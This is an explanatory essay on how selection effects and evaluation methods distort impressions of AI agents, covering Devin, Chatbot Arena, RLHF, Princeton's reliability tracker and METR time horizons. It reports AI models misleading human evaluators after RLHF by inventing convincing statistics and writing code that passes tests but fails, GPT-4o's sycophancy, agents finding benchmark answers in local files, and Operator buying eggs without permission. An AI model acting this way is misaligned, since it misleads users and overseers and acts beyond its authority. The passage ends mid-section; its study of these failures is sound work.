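Many people learn about an AI tool before they try it, through a launch video, an enthusiastic customer's post or a ranking. Someone else has picked these examples, usually because they went well. This creates a selection effect, a distortion that arises because the cases people see are not a random sample of all cases. It can happen without anyone lying, since a company that films 30 attempts at a task and publishes the best one is showing a real success.

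An agent that succeeds at a task 10% of the time has a $1-0.9^{30}$, or 96%, chance of succeeding at least once in 30 attempts, so the company will almost certainly get a video of a success. It is practically certain to get one from an agent with a 90% success rate too, so the video hardly helps viewers tell which agent they are watching. It multiplies the odds in favour of the better agent by only 1.04 (1 divided by 0.96). If the company had promised to publish its first attempt whatever happened, a success would have multiplied those odds by nine (0.9 divided by 0.1).

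AI researchers call this practice best-of-n selection: make n attempts, or build n versions, and keep the best.

### Why top scorers tend to fall back

Rankings favour lucky results in a similar way. Suppose ten systems take a test of 20 tasks, and each has a 70% chance of solving any task. They solve 14 tasks on average, but the luckiest of the ten will solve about 17, a score of about 85%. On a second test with new tasks, the same system's expected score is 70%, and it has only an 11% chance of solving 17 or more again. A customer who chose it for its 85% may well think it has got worse.

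An extreme result is usually due partly to luck that is unlikely to repeat, so later results tend to be closer to the average. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. For the same reason, a buyer who picks the top scorer will, on average, overestimate it. This is called the winner's curse, after auctions in which the highest bidder is often the person who most overestimated the item's value. Companies create the same problem for readers when they publicise only their successful pilots.

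In a real ranking the systems differ, so the winner is usually both better and luckier than average. How much of its lead will last depends on how much of the spread in scores comes from real differences. If true success rates vary between systems with variance $\tau^2$, and luck adds variance $\sigma^2$, then a system that scores $x$ when the average is $m$ has an expected true rate of about

$$m+\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}(x-m).$$

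Suppose systems' true success rates average 70%, with a standard deviation of 10 points. On a test of 20 tasks, luck also varies scores with a standard deviation of about 10 points, so on average half of any lead over the mean is luck, and a system that scores 90% will probably score about 80% next time. On a test of 200 tasks, the standard deviation from luck is only about 3 points, and a system that scores 90% will probably score about 88% next time.

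### What people concluded about Devin

The coding agent Devin has had several reputations in less than three years. Cognition, the start-up that developed it, launched it on 12 March 2024. *Introducing Devin, the first AI software engineer* (Wu, 2024) presented seven demonstrations. In one, Devin built an interactive website and put it online. In another, it fixed a bug in how an algebra program handled logarithms. In a third, it did a job from Upwork, a freelance marketplace, that involved running a computer vision model and reporting the results. Wu also reported that Devin solved 13.86% of the software problems in SWE-bench, the larger set from which SWE-bench Verified comes, compared with 1.96% for the previous best system.

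Devin completed all seven tasks in the videos, but its score meant that it failed about six out of every seven problems. The score was much better evidence because Wu explained that Cognition had tested Devin on a random quarter of the problems, without help. Wu did not state how many tasks Cognition had tried for the videos, or how many attempts each one took. With 30 attempts at each task, an agent that succeeds 10% of the time would have a 74% chance of completing all seven at least once. The videos would look the same if Cognition had done this, though there is no evidence that it did.

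The Upwork video drew the most criticism. Cognition announced that Devin had "even completed real jobs on Upwork", according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Is the “AI developer” a threat to jobs*. In April 2024 Carl Brown, a veteran developer who runs the YouTube channel Internet of Bugs, disputed this. TweakTown's *World's 'first AI software engineer' fails 85% of its assigned tasks* reports his argument that Devin hadn't done the job the client advertised and had produced errors in its own code. If Brown was right, the video would have been misleading even without cherry-picking, because it presented the wrong work as a success.

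Only a small group could use Devin at first. A team at the research company Answer.AI saw plenty of excitement on Twitter but few detailed accounts of real use, so it spent a month testing Devin on its own work. *Thoughts On A Month With Devin* describes the first task, which was to copy data from a Notion database into Google Sheets. Devin read the documentation, guided the user through the settings and finished in about an hour, with a few minutes of human effort. Another team member then used a phone to have Devin build a planet tracker to check claims about the past positions of Jupiter and Saturn. The team felt it had glimpsed the future.

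By the end of the month, the team had tried 20 tasks, with 3 successes, 14 failures and 3 inconclusive results. Two of the three successes were the first two tasks. If the successes had fallen at random among the 20, the chance of this would have been only 1.6%, so luck is probably not the whole explanation. People tend to start with small, self-contained jobs. Both early tasks created something new, whereas none of the nine tasks that involved analysing or changing existing code succeeded. But of the other six new projects, five failed and one was inconclusive, and the team could find no pattern that predicted which tasks would work.

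Some failures took a long time to recognise. Devin made a web page's colour theme, which looked fine until the user tried to modify it and found that it did nothing, because the colours came from the default theme. Devin also spent more than a day trying to set up several applications in a way the hosting service didn't allow. One team member spent several hours working through Devin's attempts at a feature, then gave up and wrote it in about 90 minutes.

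The team's 15% success rate is close to the 13.86% in Cognition's launch post. This is partly coincidence, since the tasks were different and three successes in 20 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 3% to 38%. Still, people who had paid attention to the benchmark should have been less surprised than those who had only watched the videos. TweakTown reported an 85% failure rate by counting the three inconclusive results as failures; the other 14 failures make up 70% of the tasks.

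A researcher at Stanford who builds and tests agents was similarly disappointed during a one-month subscription to Devin. *Hands-on Experience with Devin* contrasts such disappointments with the best score on SWE-bench Lite, a smaller version of the test, which rose from 0.33% in October 2023 to 55% by the start of 2025. Many of the problems it lists, such as poor communication with the user, would not show up on a benchmark where nobody talks to the agent. STORM, one of the researcher's own projects, had met the same difficulty. The system, which writes Wikipedia-style articles, did well in its published tests, but about a third of users rated its first public version 3 or lower out of 5. Some complained that their ideas changed while it was working and they couldn't update their requests. The Stanford account is only partly independent evidence about Devin, because it also analyses Answer.AI's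 cases. The researcher still considered Devin a solid step forward.

An engineer at the company Liquid AI subscribed to Devin in December 2024, on the first day that anyone could. At first, Devin's smooth operation impressed the engineer, who imagined one person commanding hundreds of agents. *Testing Devin* (2024) reports that Devin fully succeeded at only the simplest of ten tasks and partially succeeded at one other, at a total cost of $212. The engineer judged Devin to be "way worse than me + Claude".

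Four months later, the same engineer was also paying for Devin for personal projects and called $500 a month a good investment. In *Thoughts on Devin after four months* (2025), the engineer describes learning to expect Devin to do 30–50% of a job and leave the rest to a human. When the best way to build a feature wasn't clear, the engineer had two or three copies of Devin try different approaches and picked the best result. This is best-of-n selection again, but it helped the engineer, who could see all the attempts. Devin still failed at some routine upgrades. It is unclear how much of the change came from improvements to Devin and how much from the engineer learning what to ask for.

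In September 2026 Devin helped set a record in codebreaking. RSA numbers are products of two large primes, which a security company published as challenges because finding the primes is so difficult. On 3 September, Eric Lu of Cognition announced the factors of RSA-260, which has 260 digits (862 bits) (Cook, 2026, *New RSA number factored*). The largest RSA number publicly factored before then was RSA-250, in 2020.

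The first reports played down the role of AI. Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?* said Lu had seemingly not used any, though it mentioned conflicting reports. On 9 September Lu published a technical account, which kjfriedo summarised in Slovak in *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*. Devin agents had helped to write and speed up code for graphics chips (GPUs), tune its settings and organise the calculations. They used a known algorithm and existing open-source software. The work took about 4,900 GPU-days, worth roughly $414,000, but the main calculation took only about two weeks because many chips ran at once. Lu estimated that the most expensive stage cost about a tenth of what it would have with the best publicly known methods.

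The record did not last long. *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) reports that Stephen Weis, a researcher at Anthropic, factored an 896-bit number with Claude on 19 September. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) adds that the calculation ran on idle GPUs.

Several judgements of Devin are now out of date. Answer.AI's conclusion that it rarely worked fairly described the product at the time, but it is a poor guide to the version Lu used in 2026. The Liquid AI engineer changed their mind within four months, and Scientific American's first impression of the factoring lasted less than a week. Brown's criticism still applies because it concerns what Devin did in one video, which later improvements cannot change. The factoring record does not show that Devin has become reliable, because it was a single success and an expert from Cognition directed the agents.

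### Choosing the best of 27 variants

Developers can also select for a good first impression before they release a product. Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, ranks language models by public vote. A visitor enters a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and chooses the better one. Arena calculates each model's score from these votes. A model with a 100-point lead over another should win about 64% of their contests, excluding ties.

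Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that some companies had tested many unreleased variants of their models on Chatbot Arena and could publish a score for just one. They counted 10 private variants from Google and 27 from Meta tested between January and March 2025, shortly before Meta released Llama 4. They could not see these variants' scores, so they used models from Cohere, where several of the researchers work, to measure the effect of testing several variants and publishing the best score.

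The researchers first entered the same model twice under different names. The two entries scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. The researchers then entered two variants of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between. In its published response, Arena objected that the margins of error of the identical entries overlapped, so the gap between them was only statistical noise. That is true, but a company exploits this noise when it enters several variants and keeps the highest score. With margins of error like those in the test, about 21 points either way, the best of 27 identical models would on average score about 22 points above its true level.

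The two sides disagree about how big the effect is in practice. Singh and colleagues report their simulation results inconsistently, giving a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one passage and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. Arena replied that the 100-point figure depended on an arbitrary assumption about how much the variants' scores differ, and put the gain at about 11 points with 50 variants and 3,000 votes. An 11-point lead means winning 51.6% of contests instead of 50%. Neither side is neutral, since Cohere competes in the ranking that Arena runs.

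Arena also pointed out that the gain disappears as new votes come in, because a lucky score regresses to the mean. If a company had tested more than ten variants at the same time, Arena planned to mark the model's score as provisional until the model had received 2,000 new votes after release.

New votes remove the luck from choosing among 27 variants, but if the variants really differ, the company still ends up with the one that Arena's visitors like best. Arena sees this as a benefit, because a good benchmark should help people find the best model. The programmer Simon Willison objected that letting companies enter dozens of models and hide all but the best encourages them to game the ranking.

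Who is right depends on whether the answers that win a quick vote also serve people well in longer use. Singh and colleagues found some evidence that optimising for Arena brings narrow gains. When they raised the share of Arena data in one part of a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, an automated test built from Arena prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but there was little benefit on other tasks. Arena replied that ArenaHard uses an AI judge instead of human voters, so the result may not carry over to the real ranking. Singh and colleagues also warned that the ranked version of a model might not be the one customers could use.

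### Training models to win quick approval

Votes like Arena's can also serve as training data. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate or compare a model's answers, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those ratings. They then adjust the language model so that its answers get higher predicted ratings. If the raters can't tell a correct answer from one that merely looks correct, the training rewards both.

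Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested how much this matters in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. One small model answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers. A second wrote programs to solve puzzles. People judged the models' answers to 250 questions per task, from before and after RLHF. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to decide whether each answer about a passage was right. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program, and could run the code and write their own tests.

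They trained the question-answering model in two ways, once with a reward model based on Arena votes and once with one based on people's judgments of similar arguments. In all three cases, people approved of more answers after training, although the answers were hardly more likely to be correct. They also accepted many more wrong ones:

| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong answers that people accepted before RLHF | Wrong answers that people accepted after RLHF |
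|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, Arena votes | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Questions, judgments of similar arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After training, the question-answering model argued more consistently for its wrong answers and made up more convincing evidence, including statistics. The other model wrote programs that were harder to read but passed the students' tests. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the student tried but only 26.8% of the full set, compared with 58.3% for the earlier version. The students were no less careful with the trained model's programs, spending slightly longer on them and writing slightly more tests.

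The problem came from the reward, not from training itself. When Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for being correct, the answers became more accurate, and the wrong ones misled people far less often. But the programming experiment's result was partly built into its design. There weren't enough human ratings to train a reward model, so the researchers rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests, to imitate how the students checked code. The models were also very small by current standards, so the exact rates are a poor guide to today's systems. The three-minute limit on judging an unfamiliar passage also put people in a position close to that of someone trying out a tool. Someone who relied on one of the faulty programs for months would be much more likely to come across the inputs on which it fails.

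OpenAI had a related problem with ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used every week. On 24 and 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes, each of which had looked beneficial by itself. One was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

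The update had done well in OpenAI's standard tests and in an A/B test, in which a company gives a new version to a small share of users and compares their reactions with everyone else's. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific pre-launch test for sycophancy. It trusted the positive results and released the update. By Sunday 27 April it had seen enough to reverse its decision, and the next day it began to restore the earlier version.

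A larger A/B test would probably not have prevented this, because the test measured whether people liked the answers when they saw them, and people often like flattery. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. It promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. It also added tests for sycophancy and said that concerns about a model's behaviour could now block a launch even when the A/B test looked good. Still, the problem became obvious within days once everyone had the update. Before the launch, OpenAI had lacked a suitable test and had paid too little attention to the testers' doubts, and correcting this would not have required months of use.

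### What would make a demonstration informative?

Some demonstrations need no record of attempts because they only have to prove capability. Anyone can check Lu's result by dividing RSA-260 by the number Lu posted, so it would stand however many earlier attempts had failed. Devin's launch videos can be defended in the same way, though less strongly, because Answer.AI's first two tasks confirmed that Devin could do some programming jobs from start to finish, even though it failed at most of the others.

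However, dividing one number by another can't show how much of the work Devin did. People had to wait for Lu's account to learn that, and in the meantime a respected magazine guessed wrong. A demonstration of an AI system usually involves two claims, one about the result and one about how the system produced it, and viewers can rarely check the second themselves.

The most useful thing a company can disclose is the number of attempts, including attempts at tasks it left out of the video. "Three successes in 30 attempts" suggests a success rate of around 10%, and almost certainly below 30%. The company also needs to explain how it chose the tasks. Cognition did both for its benchmark score, by giving a percentage and drawing the problems at random, and it could have done the same for its videos. Promising in advance to publish every result is better still, because it prevents anyone from dropping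 the failures later.

Viewers also need to know about edits and human help. In December 2023 Google released a video in which its model Gemini seemed to watch a person's hands and drawings and chat about them without delay. Google had in fact given the model still images and written prompts. It disclosed in a note with the video that it had shortened the answers and cut the delays. In one scene Gemini appeared to recognise a game of rock, paper, scissors as the person played it, but Google had actually shown it all three gestures together and hinted that they were part of a game. Gemini could do the task in the form Google had tested, but anyone who relied on the video would have expected it to be faster and to need less help.

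The Upwork dispute shows why it also matters who decides what counts as success. If Cognition had published the client's request and the client's opinion of the result alongside Devin's work, viewers could have judged Brown's complaint for themselves.

Critics should meet the same standard, because people share striking failures as well as striking successes. Someone who read only the Liquid AI engineer's first post might have dismissed a tool that the engineer soon found worth paying for. Answer.AI set a good example by publishing a table of all 20 tasks, with what it asked for and what went wrong. Readers can see from the table that Answer.AI scored one of the three successes generously, because Devin's code for that research task was useful as a guide but not fully correct. A reader who needed working code could count that task as a failure and put the success rate at 10%.

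## Does reliability rise as fast as capability?

If reliability improved as fast as capability, newer models would gradually close the gap between first impressions and sustained use, and buyers who judge tools from a few trials would be wrong less often each year. Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University tested 15 models released between March 2024 and May 2026 and found that success rates had risen steeply while reliability had risen only a little. The significance of this finding depends on how they defined reliability.

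### Four parts of reliability

The Princeton team borrowed its categories from aviation, nuclear power and other industries where failures can kill. Consistency is whether an agent gets the same result when it repeats a task under the same conditions. Robustness is how well it performs when a user words a request differently, a tool fails or a data format changes. Predictability is whether the agent's stated confidence helps people anticipate its failures. Safety, in the team's narrow sense, is how often the agent breaks its rules and how much harm it causes when it does.

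The team tried to measure these properties separately from the success rate. For example, the rewording score is the success rate on reworded tasks divided by the success rate on the originals, so even a weak agent can get a perfect score if it does equally well on both.

The main consistency score starts from the variance of a pass-or-fail result, which is $p(1-p)$ for a task with success probability $p$. This is zero if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and it reaches its maximum of ¼ when $p$ is one half. Dividing the variance by this maximum and subtracting the result from 1 gives

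$$1-\frac{p(1-p)}{1/4} = 1-4p+4p^2 = (2p-1)^2.$$

Outcome consistency is the average of this quantity over all tasks. System A, which gets the same result on a task every time, scores 1. System B, which has an 80% chance of success on every task, scores $(2\times0.8-1)^2$, or 0.36.

### Two years of results

The team tested the models on two sets of tasks. GAIA consists of 165 questions that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. τ-bench tests customer-service agents, and the team used 26 of its original 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the other 24. The paper describes five runs of each task, with the temperature set to zero where the model allowed it.

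Further runs tested robustness. GPT-4o rewrote each request in five ways, adding typos and abbreviations like those of real users ("latest census pls"). Software injected faults such as timeouts into a fifth of tool calls, and in other runs renamed data fields and changed date formats. After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100. GPT-4o also checked the transcripts for broken rules.

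The table shows seven of the models and their scores from Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, averaged over both tests. Overall reliability is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability; it excludes safety. Calibration measures how closely an agent's confidence matches its success rate. Discrimination is the chance that the agent was more confident about a task it solved than about one it failed, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Rule compliance is the share of runs with no violation.

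| Model | Success rate | Overall reliability | Outcome consistency | Rewording | Calibration | Discrimination | Rule compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024) | 16.7% | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.36 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (March 2025) | 62.2% | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.94 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 74.6% | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.75 | 0.98 |
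| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 46.7% | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.97 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (April 2026) | 79.0% | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.94 |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | 71.1% | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.74 | 0.96 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash (May 2026) | 80.0% | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.54 | 0.99 |

Claude Opus 4.5 has the highest overall reliability, although three later models solved more tasks. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench, where a fixed set of tools and rules limits what an agent can do, but barely improved on GAIA. According to Princeton's *Benchmark* page, Opus 4.7 solved 73.3% of GAIA tasks and Opus 4.5 solved 68.5%, but their overall reliability scores were 0.84 and 0.85, respectively.

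Consistency improved little. GPT-5.5's outcome consistency on GAIA was 0.60, so on at least 40% of the tasks it succeeded in some runs and failed in others. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 0.84, and its results varied on between a sixth and a quarter of the tasks. Agents tended to take the same kinds of action in each run but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to approach a task.

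Rewording tasks reduced success more than technical faults did. Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 31% fewer GAIA tasks when GPT-4o had reworded them, but only 3% fewer when tools failed. Rewording affected newer models less, with GPT-5.5 solving 9% fewer tasks and Opus 4.7 only 4% fewer.

The clearest progress was in calibration and in following rules. In Princeton's τ-bench runs (airline, clean), confidence was off by an average of 67 percentage points for Claude 3 Haiku, 27 for GPT-5.2 and 11 for GPT-5.5. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that developers have got better at training models not to be overconfident. The τ-bench figures also fit a simpler explanation, that success rates rose while confidence stayed about the same. If all three models were overconfident throughout, their average stated confidence was about 88%, 88% and 91%, respectively.

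A model's confidence helps users decide which answers to check only if it tends to be higher for correct answers than for wrong ones. This property, called discrimination, is separate from calibration, and it got worse in some new models. On GAIA it fell from 0.77 for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 0.57 for Gemini 3.5 Flash, so the newer model's confidence is of little use for picking out its mistakes.

Claude 3 Haiku broke at least one rule in 64% of its τ-bench runs, compared with 6% for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5's violations were only slightly milder, with an average severity of 0.60 compared with 0.70 for Haiku, on a scale where 0.5 is medium and 1 is high. GPT-5.5's average is uncertain because it committed so few violations. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation in all models.

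### Checking the finding

An agent can get a high consistency score by failing the same tasks every time, which hides some real progress. Claude 3 Haiku's outcome consistency on τ-bench was 0.76, not far below GPT-5.5's 0.83, because it reliably failed most of the tasks. Their scores imply that Haiku solved at most five of the 26 tasks every time, while GPT-5.5 solved at least 15. Reliability rose a great deal when measured by pass^k, which counts only repeated success.

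The calibration score has a similar quirk, in that it penalizes underconfidence as well as overconfidence. Opus 4.7 scored lower than Opus 4.5 on GAIA because it was underconfident, the only model of the 15 that consistently was. An agent that underrates its work wastes some of its users' time on checking, but this is usually less harmful than overconfidence.

The rise in success is also hard to compare directly with the rise in overall reliability, because Haiku already scored 0.69 out of 1 for reliability. It is fairer to compare how much each shortfall shrank. Between Haiku and Gemini 3.5 Flash, the failure rate fell by about three quarters, and the distance from perfect reliability fell by about half. Reliability still lags by this measure, but the paper's phrase "small improvements" understates how much it improved.

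The consistency formula in the first preprint contained a statistical error that gave a score of zero to any task with mixed results, even four successes out of five. Readers spotted the error, and the final paper uses the formula above. With few runs per task, this formula still overstates the consistency of inconsistent agents, because a lucky streak looks like consistency. With five runs per task, System B would score 0.49 on average instead of 0.36. The τ-bench success rates Princeton published are consistent with three runs per task, not five, and with three runs System B's average score would be 0.57. With only 26 tasks, each task also accounts for almost four percentage points of the success rate.

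Some of the robustness tests were milder or less controlled than they sound. According to the paper's pseudocode, the software retried each faulty call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of recovery. Only about 2% of all calls would have ended in a failure that the agent had to deal with, so the near-perfect scores for handling faults are weak evidence of robustness. In the rewording test, one GAIA question asked for the population of the capital of the country with the Eiffel Tower, and a reworded version made it easier by naming Paris.

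Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that they used only two benchmarks, with a single scaffold for each, and made subjective choices about what to measure and how to combine the measurements. The scaffold matters a good deal, as the extra tool in Zheng and colleagues' test showed. Before the final version, Rabanser's team also had to stop agents from finding GAIA's answers in a local file or on websites, and fix a fault that made them fail every task with an Excel file. Reliability probably does lag, since the finding holds for several models from each of three companies, but the exact size of the lag is much less certain.

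### Would a capable enough model be reliable anyway?

In an appendix, Rabanser and colleagues accept that reliability follows from capability at the limit of perfect accuracy, because an agent that never fails is perfectly consistent and can be fully confident without ever being wrong. But they say this argument for simply raising capability applies only at that limit. Current models are far from it on realistic tasks, and researchers keep designing harder tests. Until models reach it, two with the same success rate can differ as much as Systems A and B do.

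A high average success rate guarantees high consistency only when an agent rarely fails. Under the consistency formula, an agent with an average success rate of $a$ must have an outcome consistency of at least $(2a-1)^2$. At 80%, this minimum is only 0.36, System B's score. It rises to 0.81 at 95% and 0.96 at 99%.

The Princeton data give this answer mixed support. The three models with success rates of 79% to 80% all have overall reliability scores between 0.84 and 0.86, so at that level the combined score adds little to the success rate. But a combined score can hide differences that matter to users, and other tests show large differences, such as the one Li and colleagues found between GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3.

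### How long a task can an agent finish, and how often?

A second measure is more encouraging. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from a non-profit research group that tests AI agents, rates tasks by how long they take a human expert. METR runs each agent six times on each of more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, and fits a curve showing how its success rate falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the fitted success rate is 50%, and the 80% time horizon is the length at which it is 80%. Both horizons use the expert's time as a measure of difficulty, and the agent is usually several times faster.

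Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives estimates from METR's May 2026 report. The best public models had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about an hour and a half. For models companies were using internally, the estimates were at least 16 hours at 50% and 3 to 4 hours at 80%. The margins of error are wide (5 to 61 hours for the 12-hour estimate), and METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable. Newer models can probably do longer tasks at both success rates.

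According to METR, the 50% and 80% horizons have followed very similar trends, so the 80% horizon has remained several times shorter as both have grown. By this measure, reliability rises as fast as capability but lags behind it. With an eightfold gap, the 80% horizon must double three times to reach the current 50% horizon. If horizons double every four months, for example, then about a year after one agent can complete a 12-hour task half the time, a successor will complete it 80% of the time.

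This is compatible with the Princeton finding because the two groups measure different things. METR fixes the success rate and measures how long the tasks can be, so any agent that succeeds more often gets a better result. Rabanser and colleagues try to remove the effect of the success rate and study the remaining pattern of successes and failures. An agent can therefore improve greatly on METR's measure but very little on theirs.

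The 80% horizon only partly measures repeatability, because it also depends on which tasks a model can do at all. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, METR found that it always succeeded at a third, always failed at a third and had mixed results on the rest. Metavert reports that METR also reviewed runs on tasks longer than eight hours and judged at least 16% of the apparent successes illegitimate.

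Many organisations need a success rate far above 80%. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring it would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. As a rough illustration, a curve like METR's, drawn through 12 hours at 50% and 1.5 hours at 80%, reaches 90% at about 27 minutes and 99% at less than one minute. The 99% figure is too far from the data to take literally, but it shows how quickly task length falls as the required success rate rises.

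### Why reviewed work tolerates more errors

Whether 80% or 90% reliability is good enough depends on what happens to the failures. Suppose a job takes 30 minutes by hand and an agent gets it wrong 10% of the time. If a person spends five minutes checking each result and redoes the bad ones, the average job takes $5+0.1\times30$, or 8 minutes, of that person's time. Even at an 80% failure rate, the agent would save one minute per job, as long as the checker caught every failure.

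Letting the agent work unattended saves those eight minutes as well, but now every failure takes effect. If fixing a failure takes $C$ minutes, failures add an average of $0.1C$ minutes per job, so skipping the check saves time only when $C$ is below 80. Fixing a badly formatted report may take less than that, but sorting out a wrong refund after the customer complains may take longer, and recovering from a deleted database certainly will. With a failure rate of 1%, the limit rises to about nine hours.

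Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent that succeeds 90% of the time but fails unpredictably may be useful as an assistant and unacceptable as an autonomous system. They think human review explains why programmers adopted coding assistants so widely despite their mistakes.

A compromise is for people to check only the results the agent is unsure about. This depends on discrimination, the agent's ability to tell its failures from its successes, which is one of the properties that have improved least. The paper finds that only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 were even modestly good at this on τ-bench.

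A supervised agent can also end up acting without supervision by accident. Geoffrey Fowler, a Washington Post columnist, asked OpenAI's Operator agent to find cheap eggs, and it placed a $31.43 order without his permission. OpenAI had meant Operator to ask users to confirm every purchase, but that safeguard relied on the agent itself to ask.

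## What gets worse as a conversation or project grows longer?

Most of the tests described so far give an agent a fresh start on every attempt. In sustained use, people continue earlier conversations, extend existing programs and let an agent build on its own work.

### More steps or worse steps?

Compounding means that a task becomes less likely to succeed as the number of steps grows, even when the error rate per step is constant. If each step succeeds with probability $s$, and a single failed step ruins the task, then a task of $n$ steps succeeds with probability $s^n$. This is the formula for pass^k, applied to the steps of one task instead of repeated attempts at it. At 99% per step, a 10-step task succeeds 90% of the time and a 100-step task 37% of the time.

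Degradation is a rise in the error rate itself as an interaction, project or deployment goes on. If the error rate in the 100-step task rose from 1% to 2% halfway through, the chance of success would be 22% instead of 37%.

A fresh start can undo degradation, at least for a while, but it doesn't reduce compounding. Reducing that takes shorter tasks, fewer errors or better recovery. An agent that noticed and repaired nine in ten of its errors would complete the 100-step task about 90% of the time.

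Later steps may also simply be harder, which looks the same as degradation on a graph of results. To separate the two effects, a test has to give the agent the same step with and without the history that normally comes before it.

METR's time horizons can't isolate the effect of length, because the long and short tasks are different tasks. The horizons also don't fit a constant failure rate per hour. With a constant rate, a 50% horizon of 12 hours would imply an 80% horizon of just under four hours, but the actual 80% horizon is an hour and a half. Some short tasks are therefore probably hard for reasons unrelated to their length.

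### One request spread over several messages

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when a user reveals a request bit by bit. They took 600 complete requests from standard tests and split each into pieces. One was a maths problem about how long Jay needs to build up 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, the user first asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for a snowball fight, then mentions his sister, his hourly rate, the target and finally the melting in later messages.

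A model that answers before the last message will probably give three hours. Jay loses eight snowballs an hour to melting, so the correct answer is five hours, and the model has to abandon its earlier answer.

A small language model played the user and revealed at most one piece of the request per message. Fifteen models attempted each request ten times, in more than 200,000 conversations. The tasks included writing Python functions, database queries and summaries. On tasks with right and wrong answers, the tested model could answer after every message and needed only one correct answer to succeed.

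Even so, every model did worse on every task. The paper's introduction describes a fall from 90% to 65%, but scores in the full results start lower, partly because two of the six tasks use demanding text scores. Averaged over all models and tasks, scores fell from about 67 to 40 out of 100, and the average model lost 39% of its original score.

To check whether the split versions had left something out or worded it badly, the researchers also gave the models all the pieces at once, as a list in one message. Scores were then 95% of those for the original requests, so most of the loss came from spreading the information over several messages.

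Laban and colleagues divided the loss into two parts. Aptitude is a model's score in its best runs (the 90th percentile), which is close to capability. Unreliability is the gap between that score and the score in its worst runs (the 10th percentile). Aptitude fell by 16%, while unreliability rose by 112%. For a typical split request, the gap was 50 points.

This division makes the models look more capable than they were, because four of the six tasks are scored pass or fail. If a model goes from solving such a task in all ten runs to solving it in two, its aptitude stays at 100 and its unreliability jumps from 0 to 100. Even a severe drop in the success rate counts as unreliability, as long as a few runs still succeed.

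In a smaller experiment with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, the researchers split 31 requests into between two and eight pieces. Both models did worse as soon as a request was split in two, and further splitting made little difference. The problem can therefore begin with the second message of a conversation.

The main cause seems to be that models answer too early, fill the gaps with guesses and then rely on their own wrong answers. Results from translation tests support this explanation. When the user gave them a document a few sentences at a time, the two models tested did about as well as when they got the whole document at once, because a new sentence rarely changes the translation of an earlier one. Setting the temperature to zero helped little, and the gap between GPT-4o's best and worst runs was still about 30 points.

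A user's best remedy is to start a new conversation with everything in one message. Restating all the pieces at the end of the old conversation helped only partly, raising GPT-4o's score on four of the tasks from 59% to 77%, compared with 93% for the original requests.

Because the user was simulated, the experiment could overstate or understate how badly real conversations go. Laban and colleagues think real conversations would go worse, because their simulated user always supplied everything the model needed and never gave up or changed the subject. But real users also read the answers, and someone who sees a model ignore the melting snowballs may correct it at once. The simulated user could only provide the next piece of information.

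Training may remove much of the problem. *Found in Conversation* reports training that recovered 75 to 100% of the performance gap between requests split across several messages and requests given all at once. If that result holds generally, the gap is a weakness of particular models rather than a limit on what language models can do, and scores from 2025 are a poor guide to any model trained this way.

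### When users change their minds

In *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, Tack, Laban and Neville (2026) tested newer models with a simulated user who also changes direction. They used a task with a known answer as the user's final request and worked backwards to invent the earlier conversation. The user might reveal details gradually, correct an earlier detail or switch from a related task. The researchers could then check the final answer with the original test's automatic check.

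The table shows GPT-5.5's success rates. Each kind of change happened twice per conversation, so the conversations in the last row had six changes.

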